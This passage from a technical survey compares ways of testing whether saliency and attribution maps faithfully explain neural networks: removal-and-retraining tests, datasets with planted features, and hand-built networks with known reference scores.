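When the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, the ranking of the methods was practically arbitrary. When the pixels are estimated instead, retraining the network hardly changes the ranking, so ROAD skips that step. This cut the time to evaluate one method from 3,903 seconds to 33, and the test now applies to the original network rather than a retrained one.

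The new filling also reversed part of ROAR's ranking. When Rong and colleagues removed the highest-ranked pixels first, filled them with a fixed colour and retrained, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad was the worst of the four Integrated Gradients variants. When they used estimated pixel values instead, it was the best, and the VarGrad variant fell from second to last. VarGrad's success in the 2018 experiments may therefore depend partly on the filling colour.

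Agreement between two versions of a test doesn't show that either is correct, because both can share the same error. Rong and colleagues add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since one method might be better at finding irrelevant pixels and another at finding relevant ones. ROAD also reduces the problem of unfamiliar images but doesn't eliminate it, because it fills large missing areas with a smooth blur unlike any photograph in the training data.

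### Fine-tuning on random masks

Another way to deal with unfamiliar images is to accustom the network to missing pixels before the test. In *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), the tester briefly fine-tunes a copy of the network on images with up to a fraction β of their features removed at random. The masks do not depend on the class or on any explanation, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from them. The same fine-tuned copy can be used to test all explanation methods, while ROAR needs new networks for each.

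The test then takes the s highest-ranked of the n features, but removes only a random part of them. That part is the share

α⁺ = min(α, βn/s)

where α is a share the tester chooses. The cap βn/s ensures that she never removes more features than the network saw missing during fine-tuning. The result is the average loss of accuracy.

Zheng and colleagues also checked such tests against a known order. They replaced increasing shares of one explanation map with noise, from none to all of it. A working test should rank the resulting maps from least to most noisy. The table shows how closely each test's ranking matches this order for ResNets when the test removes the highest-ranked pixels first, where 1 is the correct order and −1 is the exact reverse. R-Fidelity, an earlier test, also removes a random part but does no fine-tuning.

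| Test | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | 0.68 | −0.81 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.66 | −0.99 | 0.83 | −0.63 |
| R-Fidelity | 1.00 | −0.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the maps in almost exactly the wrong order, with noise ranked highest. F-Fidelity was best overall, but R-Fidelity matched it in three of the four columns, so most of the improvement seems to come from removing a random part rather than from fine-tuning.

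The fine-tuning made no difference on text. For recurrent networks that classify film reviews (SST2) or answer yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), deleting words without fine-tuning already ranked the maps correctly almost every time, perhaps because these networks coped better with missing words than image classifiers do with missing pixels. Neither network was a large language model, so the result may not apply to those.

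This check shows only that a test detects added noise, and noise doesn't make a map worse unless the map was better than noise to begin with. A test could pass and still give a better score to a clean map with a systematic fault, such as one that traces edges regardless of what the network computes.

Zheng and colleagues also prove that F-Fidelity can show how many features matter. Suppose an input has 100 features, of which 10 matter equally and the rest much less, and a map ranks those 10 at the top. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the test never removes more than 10 features. For s = 10 it removes 5 features, all of them important. For s = 20 it removes 10 of the top 20, of which 5 are important on average. For s = 40 it removes 10 of the top 40, of which only 2.5 are important on average. The damage therefore rises until s reaches 10, stays level until 20, and then falls. The value of s at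 which the rise ends is the number of important features. The proof assumes that the ranking is correct, so the curve cannot be used to check the ranking.

### Keeping the top features

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues trace ROAR's surprising results to the sign of the scores (*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, AAAI 2026). ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it removes pixels with strongly negative scores last. These pixels often lie on the object itself, and a new network can learn the class from them.

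A pixel can receive a negative score even if it supports the correct class. Suppose two classes, "kite" and "parachute", are tied, and a patch of red cloth adds 1 to the raw score for "kite" and 2 to that for "parachute". The network converts raw scores to probabilities with the softmax function, and the probability of "kite" drops from 0.5 to

e¹/(e¹ + e²) = 0.27

An explanation of the probability is then right to give the patch a negative score for "kite", although it contains evidence of a kite.

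The 2018 experiments partly support this account. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores, which ranks pixels by the size of their scores regardless of sign, the basic methods moved from below random to slightly above it. The sign can therefore explain why the basic methods did worse than random, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared did so much better than they did.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels, removing the rest and measuring the remaining accuracy. This tests whether the marked pixels are useful, not whether they are the only useful ones, so redundancy affects the result less. In the 2018 data, networks on Birdsnap reached 62.64 percent accuracy with only the top 10 percent of pixels by Integrated Gradients, against 37.24 percent with a random 10 percent. The same method had looked worse than random when its top pixels were removed. In the noise experiment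 of Zheng and colleagues, even plain removal and ROAR produced the correct order on both image datasets when the top pixels were kept.

To save time and stay closer to the original network, the fastest version, KAFT-C, retrains only the last layer, on a tenth of the training images. By the estimate of Cai and colleagues, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. A companion test removes pixels by the size of their scores instead. The area between the two accuracy curves measures how well a map separates relevant from irrelevant pixels. The results for ImageNet include a Swin Transformer, a vision transformer:

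| Method | ResNet-50 | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected Gradients (many baselines) | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Integrated Gradients with added noise | 30.07 | 30.05 |

Integrated Gradients did well on the ResNet but was hardly better than random on the transformer. Cai and colleagues suggest that the path from the baseline may run mostly through regions where the output is flat, or that joint effects may cancel along it. For example, (x₁ − x₂)² has zero slope in both features along the whole path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (1, 1), so both features score zero, although changing either one alone changes the output. Added noise moves the points off the straight line, which would explain the better result in the last row. Cai and colleagues did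 not test either explanation separately.

Cai and colleagues' argument for the new tests is partly circular. They expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad, and SmoothGrad to beat the gradient, on theoretical grounds. When the tests produced that order on three small datasets, they took it as confirmation that the tests work. When the results for the transformer didn't follow that order, they blamed Integrated Gradients rather than the test. They also fill the removed pixels with the baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may favour it, as setting features to zero did in Han and colleagues' experiments. Cai and colleagues defend the choice because an explanation relative to a baseline makes sense only for that baseline, and they criticise ROAD for using other values.

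A fixed filling value also leaves the mask visible. In a test that rewards high accuracy, leaked class information improves a method's result instead of spoiling it. Retraining only the last layer limits how much of the leak the network can exploit, but does not rule it out. The tests therefore solve different problems:

| Test | Unfamiliar images | Network tested | Class information in the mask |
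|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | Not addressed | Original | Little effect, since nothing is retrained |
| ROAR | Solved by retraining | New | Lowers the result of a good map |
| ROAD | Reduced by estimating pixels | Original | Mostly hidden |
| F-Fidelity | Reduced by fine-tuning and a cap | Fine-tuned copy | Random masks teach none |
| KAFT-C | Reduced in the last layer only | Original with a new last layer | Can raise the result |

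### A preference for blurred maps

None of these changes deals directly with the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing pixels that use neither the network nor the content of the image. One deletes single pixels at random, and the other deletes one random rectangle of the same total area. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, the retrained networks had the following accuracies:

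| Share removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

A rectangle placed at random scores very well as an explanation under ROAR, because a network can reconstruct much of an image from scattered pixels but can't recover an object that has been removed completely. The random ranking that Hooker and colleagues used as their control deleted scattered pixels, so it was a poor comparison for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, whose rankings lead to the removal of whole objects. Some of the advantage of those two methods may come only from the shape of the regions removed.

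Song and colleagues then blurred existing maps before running the tests. Blurring uses only the map A, so by the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, the blurred map Ã cannot contain more information about the model side Z (the network and the explanation method) than the original did:

I(Z; Ã | X) ≤ I(Z; A | X)

It nevertheless improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD result in 78 of 81, counting even very small improvements. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* had also found that smoothing its own method's maps raised their ROAR result to the level of Grad-CAM's.

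The better results may still be deserved despite the inequality. If a network responds to whole regions, averaging neighbouring scores may remove noise and produce a more accurate ranking, even though it adds no information. But the experiment shows that a higher score doesn't prove that a method reveals more about the network. A fairer control would be a random map with the same amount of blur as the map under test, because the two would then differ only in where they place importance.

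## Datasets in which the deciding feature was planted

A removal test damages the image, so the tester still has to infer what the network relied on in the original. She can avoid this by choosing in advance what the network will rely on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, illustrate the idea with X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. If only the cancer centre prints a timestamp in the corner of its images, a network can predict cancer from the timestamp. To create such a fault on purpose, a tester plants a feature that predicts the label, trains a network, confirms that the network depends on the feature, and checks whether explanation maps highlight it. Confirming the dependence is the hardest step, because a network that can predict the label in several ways may not use the planted feature.

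### Objects pasted into scenes

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them at random places into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, has 1,000 images for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The tester only needs to know that a dog is more important to the first network than to the second, not how important it is to either.

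To confirm this, Yang and Kim removed the object or the scene and measured accuracy:

| Test images | Object network | Scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object in a scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on a grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The two low figures had to be close to 10 percent, because every object appears equally often in every scene and so gives no clue to the scene. The informative figures are 93.1 and 95.5 percent, which show that neither network needs the part of the image that the other classifies and that both do slightly better without it.

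Three measures use this knowledge. Each rescales a map's scores to between 0 and 1 and averages them over the object's region.

- **Model contrast score:** the region's average score for the object network minus its average score for the scene network. A method that only traced outlines would score about 0.
- **Input dependence rate:** the share of images in which the scene network's map gives the region a lower score when it contains the object than when it contains the original scenery. Randomly chosen regions give about 50 percent.
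- **Input independence rate:** the share of images in which adding a dog that leaves the network's output nearly unchanged also changes the region's score by less than 10 percent. Yang and Kim create such a dog by adjusting its pixels with gradient descent.

Grad-CAM had the highest model contrast score of the explanation maps, and only TCAV, which scores whole concepts instead of pixels, did better. Grad-CAM and the gradient did best on the other two measures. In over 80 percent of images, most of the remaining methods scored the dog much higher than the scenery, even though the dog had no effect. But the gradient had a low model contrast score, so the choice of method depends on which mistake a user most wants to avoid.

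The third measure is the least convincing, because an unchanged output does not prove that the dog has no effect. In the two-variable model x₁ − x₂, adding 1 to both variables leaves the output unchanged because the two effects cancel. The gradient stays at (1, −1) and passes, while gradient times input changes from (2.5, −2) to (3.5, −3) and fails, although both contributions have grown. The dog found by gradient descent may also leave the output unchanged because its effects cancel. Yang and Kim take the poor results of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients as a reason to doubt multiplying explanations by the image, but the measure favours methods that leave out this multiplication.

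They also trained ten scene networks on data in which dogs appeared in one to ten of the scene classes, always including bamboo forests. The more classes have dogs, the less a dog should help to identify a bamboo forest. When only bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on them from 97 to 78 percent. When all ten classes had dogs, it lowered accuracy from 95 to 93 percent. The drop was 14 to 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs and close to zero when seven or more did, so the ten networks provide only two levels of importance.

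In that network's training data, every image with a dog was labelled "bamboo forest", yet the network still recognised 78 percent of bamboo forests without a dog. A planted feature can therefore predict a class perfectly and still be only one of the features the network uses.

### Reassigning the labels

In 2020, Adebayo and co-authors published a dataset that paired dogs and birds with different backgrounds, and they held that a correct map should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the background alone, with the animal alone and with both, so nobody could say which of the two a correct map should highlight.

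Their solution is to make the rest of the image useless. In a task with two classes, each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise receives the other one. A network that ignores the planted feature then has an expected accuracy of at most

max(r, 1 − r)

At r = 0.5 the original content carries no information about the new label. The tester then alters only the images whose new label is positive, for example by adding a watermark. With 200 test images, a network that ignored the watermark would have a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ of reaching 95 percent accuracy. At r = 0.9 this probability can be as high as 0.8 percent, so high accuracy is weaker evidence that the network uses the watermark when most of the original labels are kept.

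The network can also use the absence of an alteration. Suppose that positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom. A network can solve the task by checking only the top edge, and the correct map for a negative image would then highlight an empty strip. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every place where any alteration could occur as the correct region R. They score a map by the share of its total that lies there:

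Attr(R) = Σ_{i in R} |eᵢ| / Σᵢ |eᵢ|

For an accurate network trained with r = 0.5, this share should be close to 1.

They collected photographs of easily confused bird species from Flickr and used five alterations: a blurred periphery, a darkened centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe with random pixels, and a watermark. Of the 100 networks they trained with r = 0.5, 70 percent exceeded 95 percent accuracy. They tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on these networks. No method consistently scored close to 1. SHAP did best, averaging 0.69 when the correct region covered 40 percent of the image; a random map would score 0.40. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

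As a network learns to use the planted feature during training, that feature's share of the map should rise. This happened consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP also gave larger watermarks a larger share, while the other combinations of method and alteration showed no consistent trend. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying because people most need help with artefacts they can hardly see.

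They then varied r from 0.5 to 1 and compared the maps with a Shapley value calculated from accuracy. For a perfectly accurate network, the planted region should receive a share of at least

1.5 − r

SHAP roughly followed this rule, as did the gradient for images with the watermark, but the maps for the other alterations did not. The rule is questionable, however, because it describes the data ground truth, not the model ground truth. At r = 1 all the labels are original, so a network could classify every bird correctly without using the watermark. The rule would still assign half of the total to the watermark, because the calculation measures how well the watermark predicts the label in the data. Zhou and colleagues call a step of the calculation somewhat counter-intuitive and leave open whether its implication is reasonable.

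### What high accuracy proves

The experiment with r = 0.5 has a firmer basis, but even there accuracy does not fully determine the correct map. Suppose a network computes the score

f = 4m + z

where m is 1 if the watermark is present and −1 if it is absent, and z depends on the bird and lies between −2 and 2. The sign of the score always matches m, so the network is always right. But for an image with m = 1 and z = 2, the bird contributes 2 of the 6 points. A faithful map relative to a baseline of zero would then place only two thirds of its total on the watermark.

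Zhou and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They accept that other features may influence an imperfect network, but consider the effect small at 95 percent accuracy. They add that a user mainly needs to know that the accuracy comes from the planted feature. This is a good argument about accuracy, but the methods explain a score for one image, and other features can change that score without changing the predicted class. SHAP's average of 0.69 therefore does not mean that 31 percent of its map is wrong. To find out how much the other features matter, a tester would have to keep the watermark fixed, swap the birds and measure how much the score varies.

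### Planted words

Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on text. They gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative, so that only these articles predicted the label. They trained a recurrent network with attention, a set of weights that determine how much each word's representation contributes to the summary of the review. The network was more than 97 percent accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet over 11 training runs, the articles, which made up 7.9 percent of the words, received on average only 10.3 percent of the attention.

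In a second version, the articles in one half of each review predicted the label and those in the other half did not. When the predictive articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 percent of the attention, while those in the first half received about 12.6 percent. A reader who treated attention as importance would have judged both groups about equally important.

The architecture may explain part of this result. The recurrent network processes the review in both directions before it applies attention, so the representation of "beer" can contain information about the article before it. Attention to "beer" may then correctly describe which representation the network used, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the word "beer" mattered.

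Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which select some words and then classify the review from those words alone. In the first version of the task, these models selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of each review. In the second version, they missed some predictive articles and selected meaningless ones, especially when trained with reinforcement learning. So a rationale can include words that made no difference to the prediction, even though the classifier received only the words in the rationale.

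In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues (2021) tested the four most popular methods for explaining text classifiers by planting lexical shortcuts, which are words that give away the label. They varied each method's configuration, and some configurations with a poor reputation uncovered shortcuts better than ones that other researchers had called superior. A developer who wants to find shortcuts therefore has to test the exact configuration she plans to use rather than rely on the method's reputation.

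### One relevant object among several

In the tests described so far, the same type of feature decides every example. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020), the relevant object depends on a question about a picture. The pictures are computer-generated and show three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders. To answer "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", a network needs information from that sphere. The dataset has 39,761 simple questions about one object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve comparing or counting objects. The network under test answered 98.2 percent of the simple questions correctly.

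The main score is again the share of a map's total that lies in the correct region. The table shows its average for simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column includes only targets of more than 1,000 pixels.

| Method | On the target | On any object | On the target, if large |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
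| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| DeConvNet | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The methods ranked in largely the same order on complex questions. This ranking conflicts with the results of the weight randomisation test, which Guided Backpropagation failed and Grad-CAM passed, and of ROAR, in which Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did worse than random rankings. Arras and colleagues attribute the conflict to the other tests, which alter the model or the data and so are too far removed from the prediction being explained.

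The results for Guided Backpropagation contradict the idea that it only traces outlines. About four fifths of the attribution it placed on objects was on the target, whereas an edge detector would have highlighted the same objects whatever the question. Yona and Greenfeld likewise found that Guided Backpropagation could distinguish relevant from irrelevant objects on suitable tasks. These findings do not refute the randomisation result, because a method's output can depend on the question and still be insensitive to many of the weights.

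Grad-CAM scores low because its coarse grid spreads importance well beyond a small object. For large targets, its score rises from 0.09 to 0.29. A second score, which measures the share of top-ranked pixels that lie on the target regardless of how importance is spread, also rises, from 0.17 to 0.55.

The table probably overstates how well the methods would do in practice. Arras and colleagues used the scores on these same questions to choose each method's settings and one of ten ways to combine the colour channels, and nobody can do that with real photographs. The settings matter a great deal for Integrated Gradients, which scored 0.71 with the average colour as its baseline but only 0.27 with black. The group also had a stake in the result, since Samek is one of the inventors of LRP, the winning method.

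To check whether the network uses the target object, Arras and colleagues repeated the test with questions about colour, which can be answered only from the object itself. The scores were similar, and they concluded that the network uses the target for all questions. This reasoning is circular because it relies on the maps that the test is meant to judge. The network might also infer an object's shape from its shadow, which they acknowledge lies outside the region they count as correct.

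### Birds with removable parts

To avoid relying on maps for this check, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) generated 50 species of cartoon bird in *FunnyBirds*, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. They can render any bird again without one of these parts, and they take the resulting drop in the class score as the part's true importance. They also randomly removed parts from half of the training images, so a bird without a beak is not unfamiliar to the network. This solves the main problem of ordinary removal tests, which is that the network has not been trained on images with parts removed.

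Their correctness score compares the order of the five parts in the map with the order of these drops:

correctness = ½ + ρ/2

where ρ is the average rank correlation, so 0.5 means no relation. A separate completeness score measures how well a map identifies the set of parts that matter, without ranking them. The results for Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM on three networks were as follows:

| Network | Method | Completeness | Correctness |
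|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Integrated Gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| VGG-16 | Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Vision transformer | Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer | Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 |

Of the 24 combinations of network and method, RISE, which masks random areas of the image, had the highest correctness when applied to the vision transformer. It scored 0.79, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.58. The methods thus find the important parts fairly well but do not reliably rank them. Which method does better also depends on the network, so a test on one architecture does not show which method to use on another.

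Hesse and colleagues offer two explanations for the low correctness. The methods may be poor at ranking, or one number per part may be too simple a description of the network. The second explanation is plausible because the 50 species are a small sample of 2,592 possible combinations, so two or three parts are often enough to identify a species. If a bird's beak and tail each rule out all other species, the network may lose little when either one disappears, and small differences then decide the "true" order. Hesse and colleagues say they assume a simplified model in which each part acts individually, and that the real model may not work this way.

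Hesse and colleagues' overall averages also need careful interpretation. LIME averaged only about 0.3 out of 1 because they gave it zeros for two measures that do not apply to its yes-or-no maps, although its completeness was between 0.86 and 0.91. They themselves doubt that a single score can properly compare methods.

### Shapes in correlated noise

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, add the difficulty of suppressor variables. They hide a T-shaped or an L-shaped figure, like the pieces in Tetris, in the noise of a 64 by 64 image:

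x = α·a + (1 − α)·η

The figure is a, the background is η, and α sets how clearly the figure stands out. In the linear task, each figure has a fixed position and its shape determines the class. Three other tasks require a non-linear network. In one, the figure multiplies the background instead of adding to it. In another, it can move and rotate. In the XOR task, both figures appear and the class depends on whether they have the same sign, meaning both brighten or both darken the background.

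The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the figure helps a network estimate and subtract the noise inside it. That pixel is a suppressor, and Clark and colleagues count any importance an explanation method assigns to it as an error.

They tested 16 explanation methods on a linear model, a fully connected network and a convolutional network. Most methods did worse with smoothed noise than with independent noise, as the theory of suppressors predicts. With smoothed noise, a Laplace filter, a simple edge detector, beat nearly all the methods on the XOR task and the task with moving figures. Networks with similar accuracy could produce maps of very different quality. PatternNet and PatternAttribution, designed partly to deal with suppressors, did well on the linear task and best on XOR, but poorly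 when the figures moved. PatternLocal, introduced by Gjølbye and colleagues in 2025, reduced the errors on the non-linear tasks but did not beat the edge detectors on moving figures in smoothed noise.

A network that subtracts background noise does use the background, so the ranking applies only to users who want to find pixels associated with the label. How well the edge detector does also depends on how visible the figures are. Clark and colleagues raised α until the networks could solve each task. With smoothed noise, the linear task needed an α of only 0.02, but the task with moving figures needed 0.375, which made the figures easy for an edge detector to find, so they advise caution about this task.

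### From planted features to natural ones

Yang and Kim accept that a method that does well on BAM may fail on real photographs. They argue that the test is still useful because a method that fails an easy test will probably fail a harder one. Their argument is reasonable if the planted feature is a simpler version of the natural one, but the two may be different kinds of feature. For example, a method that misses a blurred periphery, which is large and has no clear outline, might still find a small, distinct cue such as a logo. A method can also fail because of a single setting, such as the black baseline in CLEVR-XAI.

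A method's success on these datasets is even harder to generalize to natural images, because most of the datasets isolate one cue, while in natural images several cues usually predict the label together. Hesse and colleagues compare their dataset to a controlled laboratory experiment and recommend using it alongside benchmarks on natural images. Clark and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that a benchmark unlike the real task could lead someone to reject a method that would have worked.

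Zhou and colleagues offer the most practical reply, which is to do a dry run. Before a hospital uses explanation maps to look for timestamps in its X-rays, it can plant timestamps in its own images, train a network that has to use them, and check that the maps highlight them. The hospital then only has to assume that the method works equally well on a similar artefact in similar images. Zhou and colleagues also suggest using generative models to plant more realistic features, because these models can change the content of a photograph without leaving an obvious patch.

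### Faults that the user does not suspect

A dry run works only for faults that someone has thought of. If the hospital already suspects the timestamps, it can test the network directly on images with and without them and doesn't need an explanation map. Maps would be most valuable for faults that nobody suspects.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help users detect spurious signals they don't already know to look for. They planted such signals in partly artificial datasets and trained networks that verifiably relied on them. They examined three types of explanation: feature attribution, scores for human concepts, and rankings of the training examples that influenced a prediction. None was effective, especially when the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background.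 Feature attribution could also suggest that a network depended on a spurious signal when it did not. Users therefore cannot rely on the look of an attribution map to decide whether a network has this fault.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, stating in its subtitle that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation on this task. But the task involves comparing explanations of networks with and without the fault, so a good score would not guarantee that someone with only one network, and no faultless copy, would notice anything.

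In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) use planted triggers, which are features that make an image classifier output a class chosen by the attacker. An explanation map explains an image that the user supplies, so even a perfectly faithful map cannot highlight a trigger that appears in none of the user's images. Feature synthesis tools generate images from the network itself, so they could in principle reveal a trigger the user has never seen.

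## Networks whose correct explanation is known by construction

A tester can plant a feature in the data, but training still determines how the network uses that feature. To remove this uncertainty, several researchers control the network itself by building pairs of networks that must behave identically, setting the weights by hand, or rewriting a trained network in a form that shows what it computes.

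### Two networks that differ by a constant

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, compare two networks that make the same prediction in every case. One takes an input x. The other takes the same input with a constant c added, as happens when someone changes how the data are encoded. If the first layer of the original network computes Wx + b, its partner keeps all the weights and changes only this bias:

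b′ = b − Wc

The partner's first layer then returns

W(x + c) + b′ = Wx + Wc + b − Wc = Wx + b

All the later layers receive the same values as before, so f₂(x + c) = f₁(x) for every x. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues argue that the explanations should also match, a requirement they call input invariance.

The gradient meets it, because differentiating both sides gives ∇f₂(x + c) = ∇f₁(x). SmoothGrad meets it as well if the noise is the same. So do DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation, which depend only on the weights and on which ReLUs are on. Gradient times input does not:

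(x + c) ⊙ ∇f₂(x + c) = x ⊙ ∇f₁(x) + c ⊙ ∇f₁(x)

The last term depends on the encoding. Using a picture as c could make traces of that picture appear in the map without changing any prediction.

Changing the units has the same effect. Suppose a model predicts the demand for cold drinks as 0.1 times the temperature in °C plus 0.05 times the humidity in percent. On a given day, the temperature is 20 °C and the humidity is 60 percent.

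| Quantity | Model in Celsius | Model in kelvin |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (20, 60) | (293.15, 60) |
| Bias | 0 | −27.3 |
| Output | 5 | 5 |
| Gradient | (0.1, 0.05) | (0.1, 0.05) |
| Gradient times input | (2, 3) | (29.3, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, 3) | (29.3, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 °C and 0% | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

Humidity matters more in Celsius and temperature matters more in kelvin, although the two models always agree.

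The usual reply is that the baseline should shift too. Zero means the freezing point of water in one model and absolute zero in the other, so using zero as the baseline for both compares the input with two different temperatures. If the baseline x′ becomes x′ + c for the shifted network, the constant cancels in Integrated Gradients, since (x + c) − (x′ + c) = x − x′. Occlusion and Shapley values also stay the same if their replacement values shift by c. Gradient times input has a built-in baseline of zero, so it needs an explicit baseline for this fix to work.

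The reply succeeds if the user chose the baseline deliberately. But the software often fills in zeros by default, and what zero means depends on how the data are encoded. Zero is black if pixel values run from 0 to 1, and white if they run from −1 to 0. In a table of data, it is the average if the columns were standardised, and the smallest value if they were scaled to between 0 and 1. The test therefore exposes a common, careless default more than a fault in Integrated Gradients.

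### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed a related axiom, implementation invariance. If two networks return the same output for every input, they must receive the same explanation, however they compute that output. The gradient, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and exact Shapley values satisfy the axiom because they depend only on the function. Guided Backpropagation violates it. Take

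f(x) = ReLU(x) and g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The networks f and g compute the same function, and both have a slope of 1 at x = 1. But Guided Backpropagation discards the negative gradient passed back through g's second ReLU, so it gives x a score of 1 in f and 2 in g.

The axiom does not cover the shifted pair, because those two networks return different outputs for the same input values. Guided Backpropagation can therefore pass the constant-shift test and violate the axiom, while Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline of zero does the reverse. A method that gave every feature a score of zero would satisfy both requirements, so meeting both does not show that an explanation is correct.

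### XAI-Units

To test correctness, one needs reference scores. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, provide them for small networks whose weights they set by hand. Each network isolates one behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one small piece of a program, and comes with artificial data that it predicts perfectly. The main units are:

- **Weighted sum:** every feature has a fixed weight.
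- **Conflict:** a yes-or-no feature cancels the effect of a numerical one. For example, a normal temperature is less reassuring if the patient has just taken a drug against fever.
- **Interaction:** a yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a numerical one.
- **Pertinent negative:** the value 0 changes the output, as a heart rate of 0 would.
- **AND and OR:** the output is a logical function of the features.

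For the interaction unit, suppose a credit score M depends on a salary x, with weight 1 for younger clients (c = 0) and weight 3 for older ones (c = 1). An older client with x = 2 gets a score of 6. Lee and colleagues set the salary to its baseline of 0 first, and then the age group:

e_x = M(2, 1) − M(0, 1) = 6 − 0 = 6

e_c = M(0, 1) − M(0, 0) = 0 − 0 = 0

The reference gives the age group 0, although the client would have scored only 2 if she were younger. Resetting the age group first would have given it 6 − 2 = 4 and left 2 for the salary. Shapley values average the two orders, which gives 4 for the salary and 2 for the age group. Their mean squared error against the reference (6, 0) is 4, even though they were calculated correctly.

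The table shows the mean squared errors on the hand-set networks. DeepLIFT is related to LRP, and Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values from random orders.

| Method | Weighted sum | Conflict | Interaction | Pertinent negative | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
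| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |
| LIME (linear) | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |

The order of removal also affects the results for conflicts, where Lee and colleagues reset the yes-or-no feature first. Suppose x = 2 adds 2 to the output, and c = 1 cancels it. The reference scores are then −2 for c and 2 for x. The gradient-based methods gave both features a score of zero, which counts as an error. But if the conflict unit used the interaction unit's order, both reference scores would be zero, and the gradient-based methods would be right.

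The zero error of Integrated Gradients on interactions also depends on how the hand-set network behaves at values of c that never occur in the data. The data contain only c = 0 and c = 1, but the path from the baseline passes through the values in between. If the network computed x(1 + 2c) there, Integrated Gradients would return (4, 2), the same as Shapley values, so its error would not be zero. On networks that Lee and colleagues trained on the same data, its error was 0.084, slightly higher than the 0.074 of Shapley sampling.

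For conflicts, by contrast, the error of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.175 on the hand-set network to 0.060 on trained networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that trained networks spread a conflict over several neurons, whereas their hand-set network switches off a single neuron. A method's rank on hand-set networks is therefore weak evidence of its rank on trained ones.

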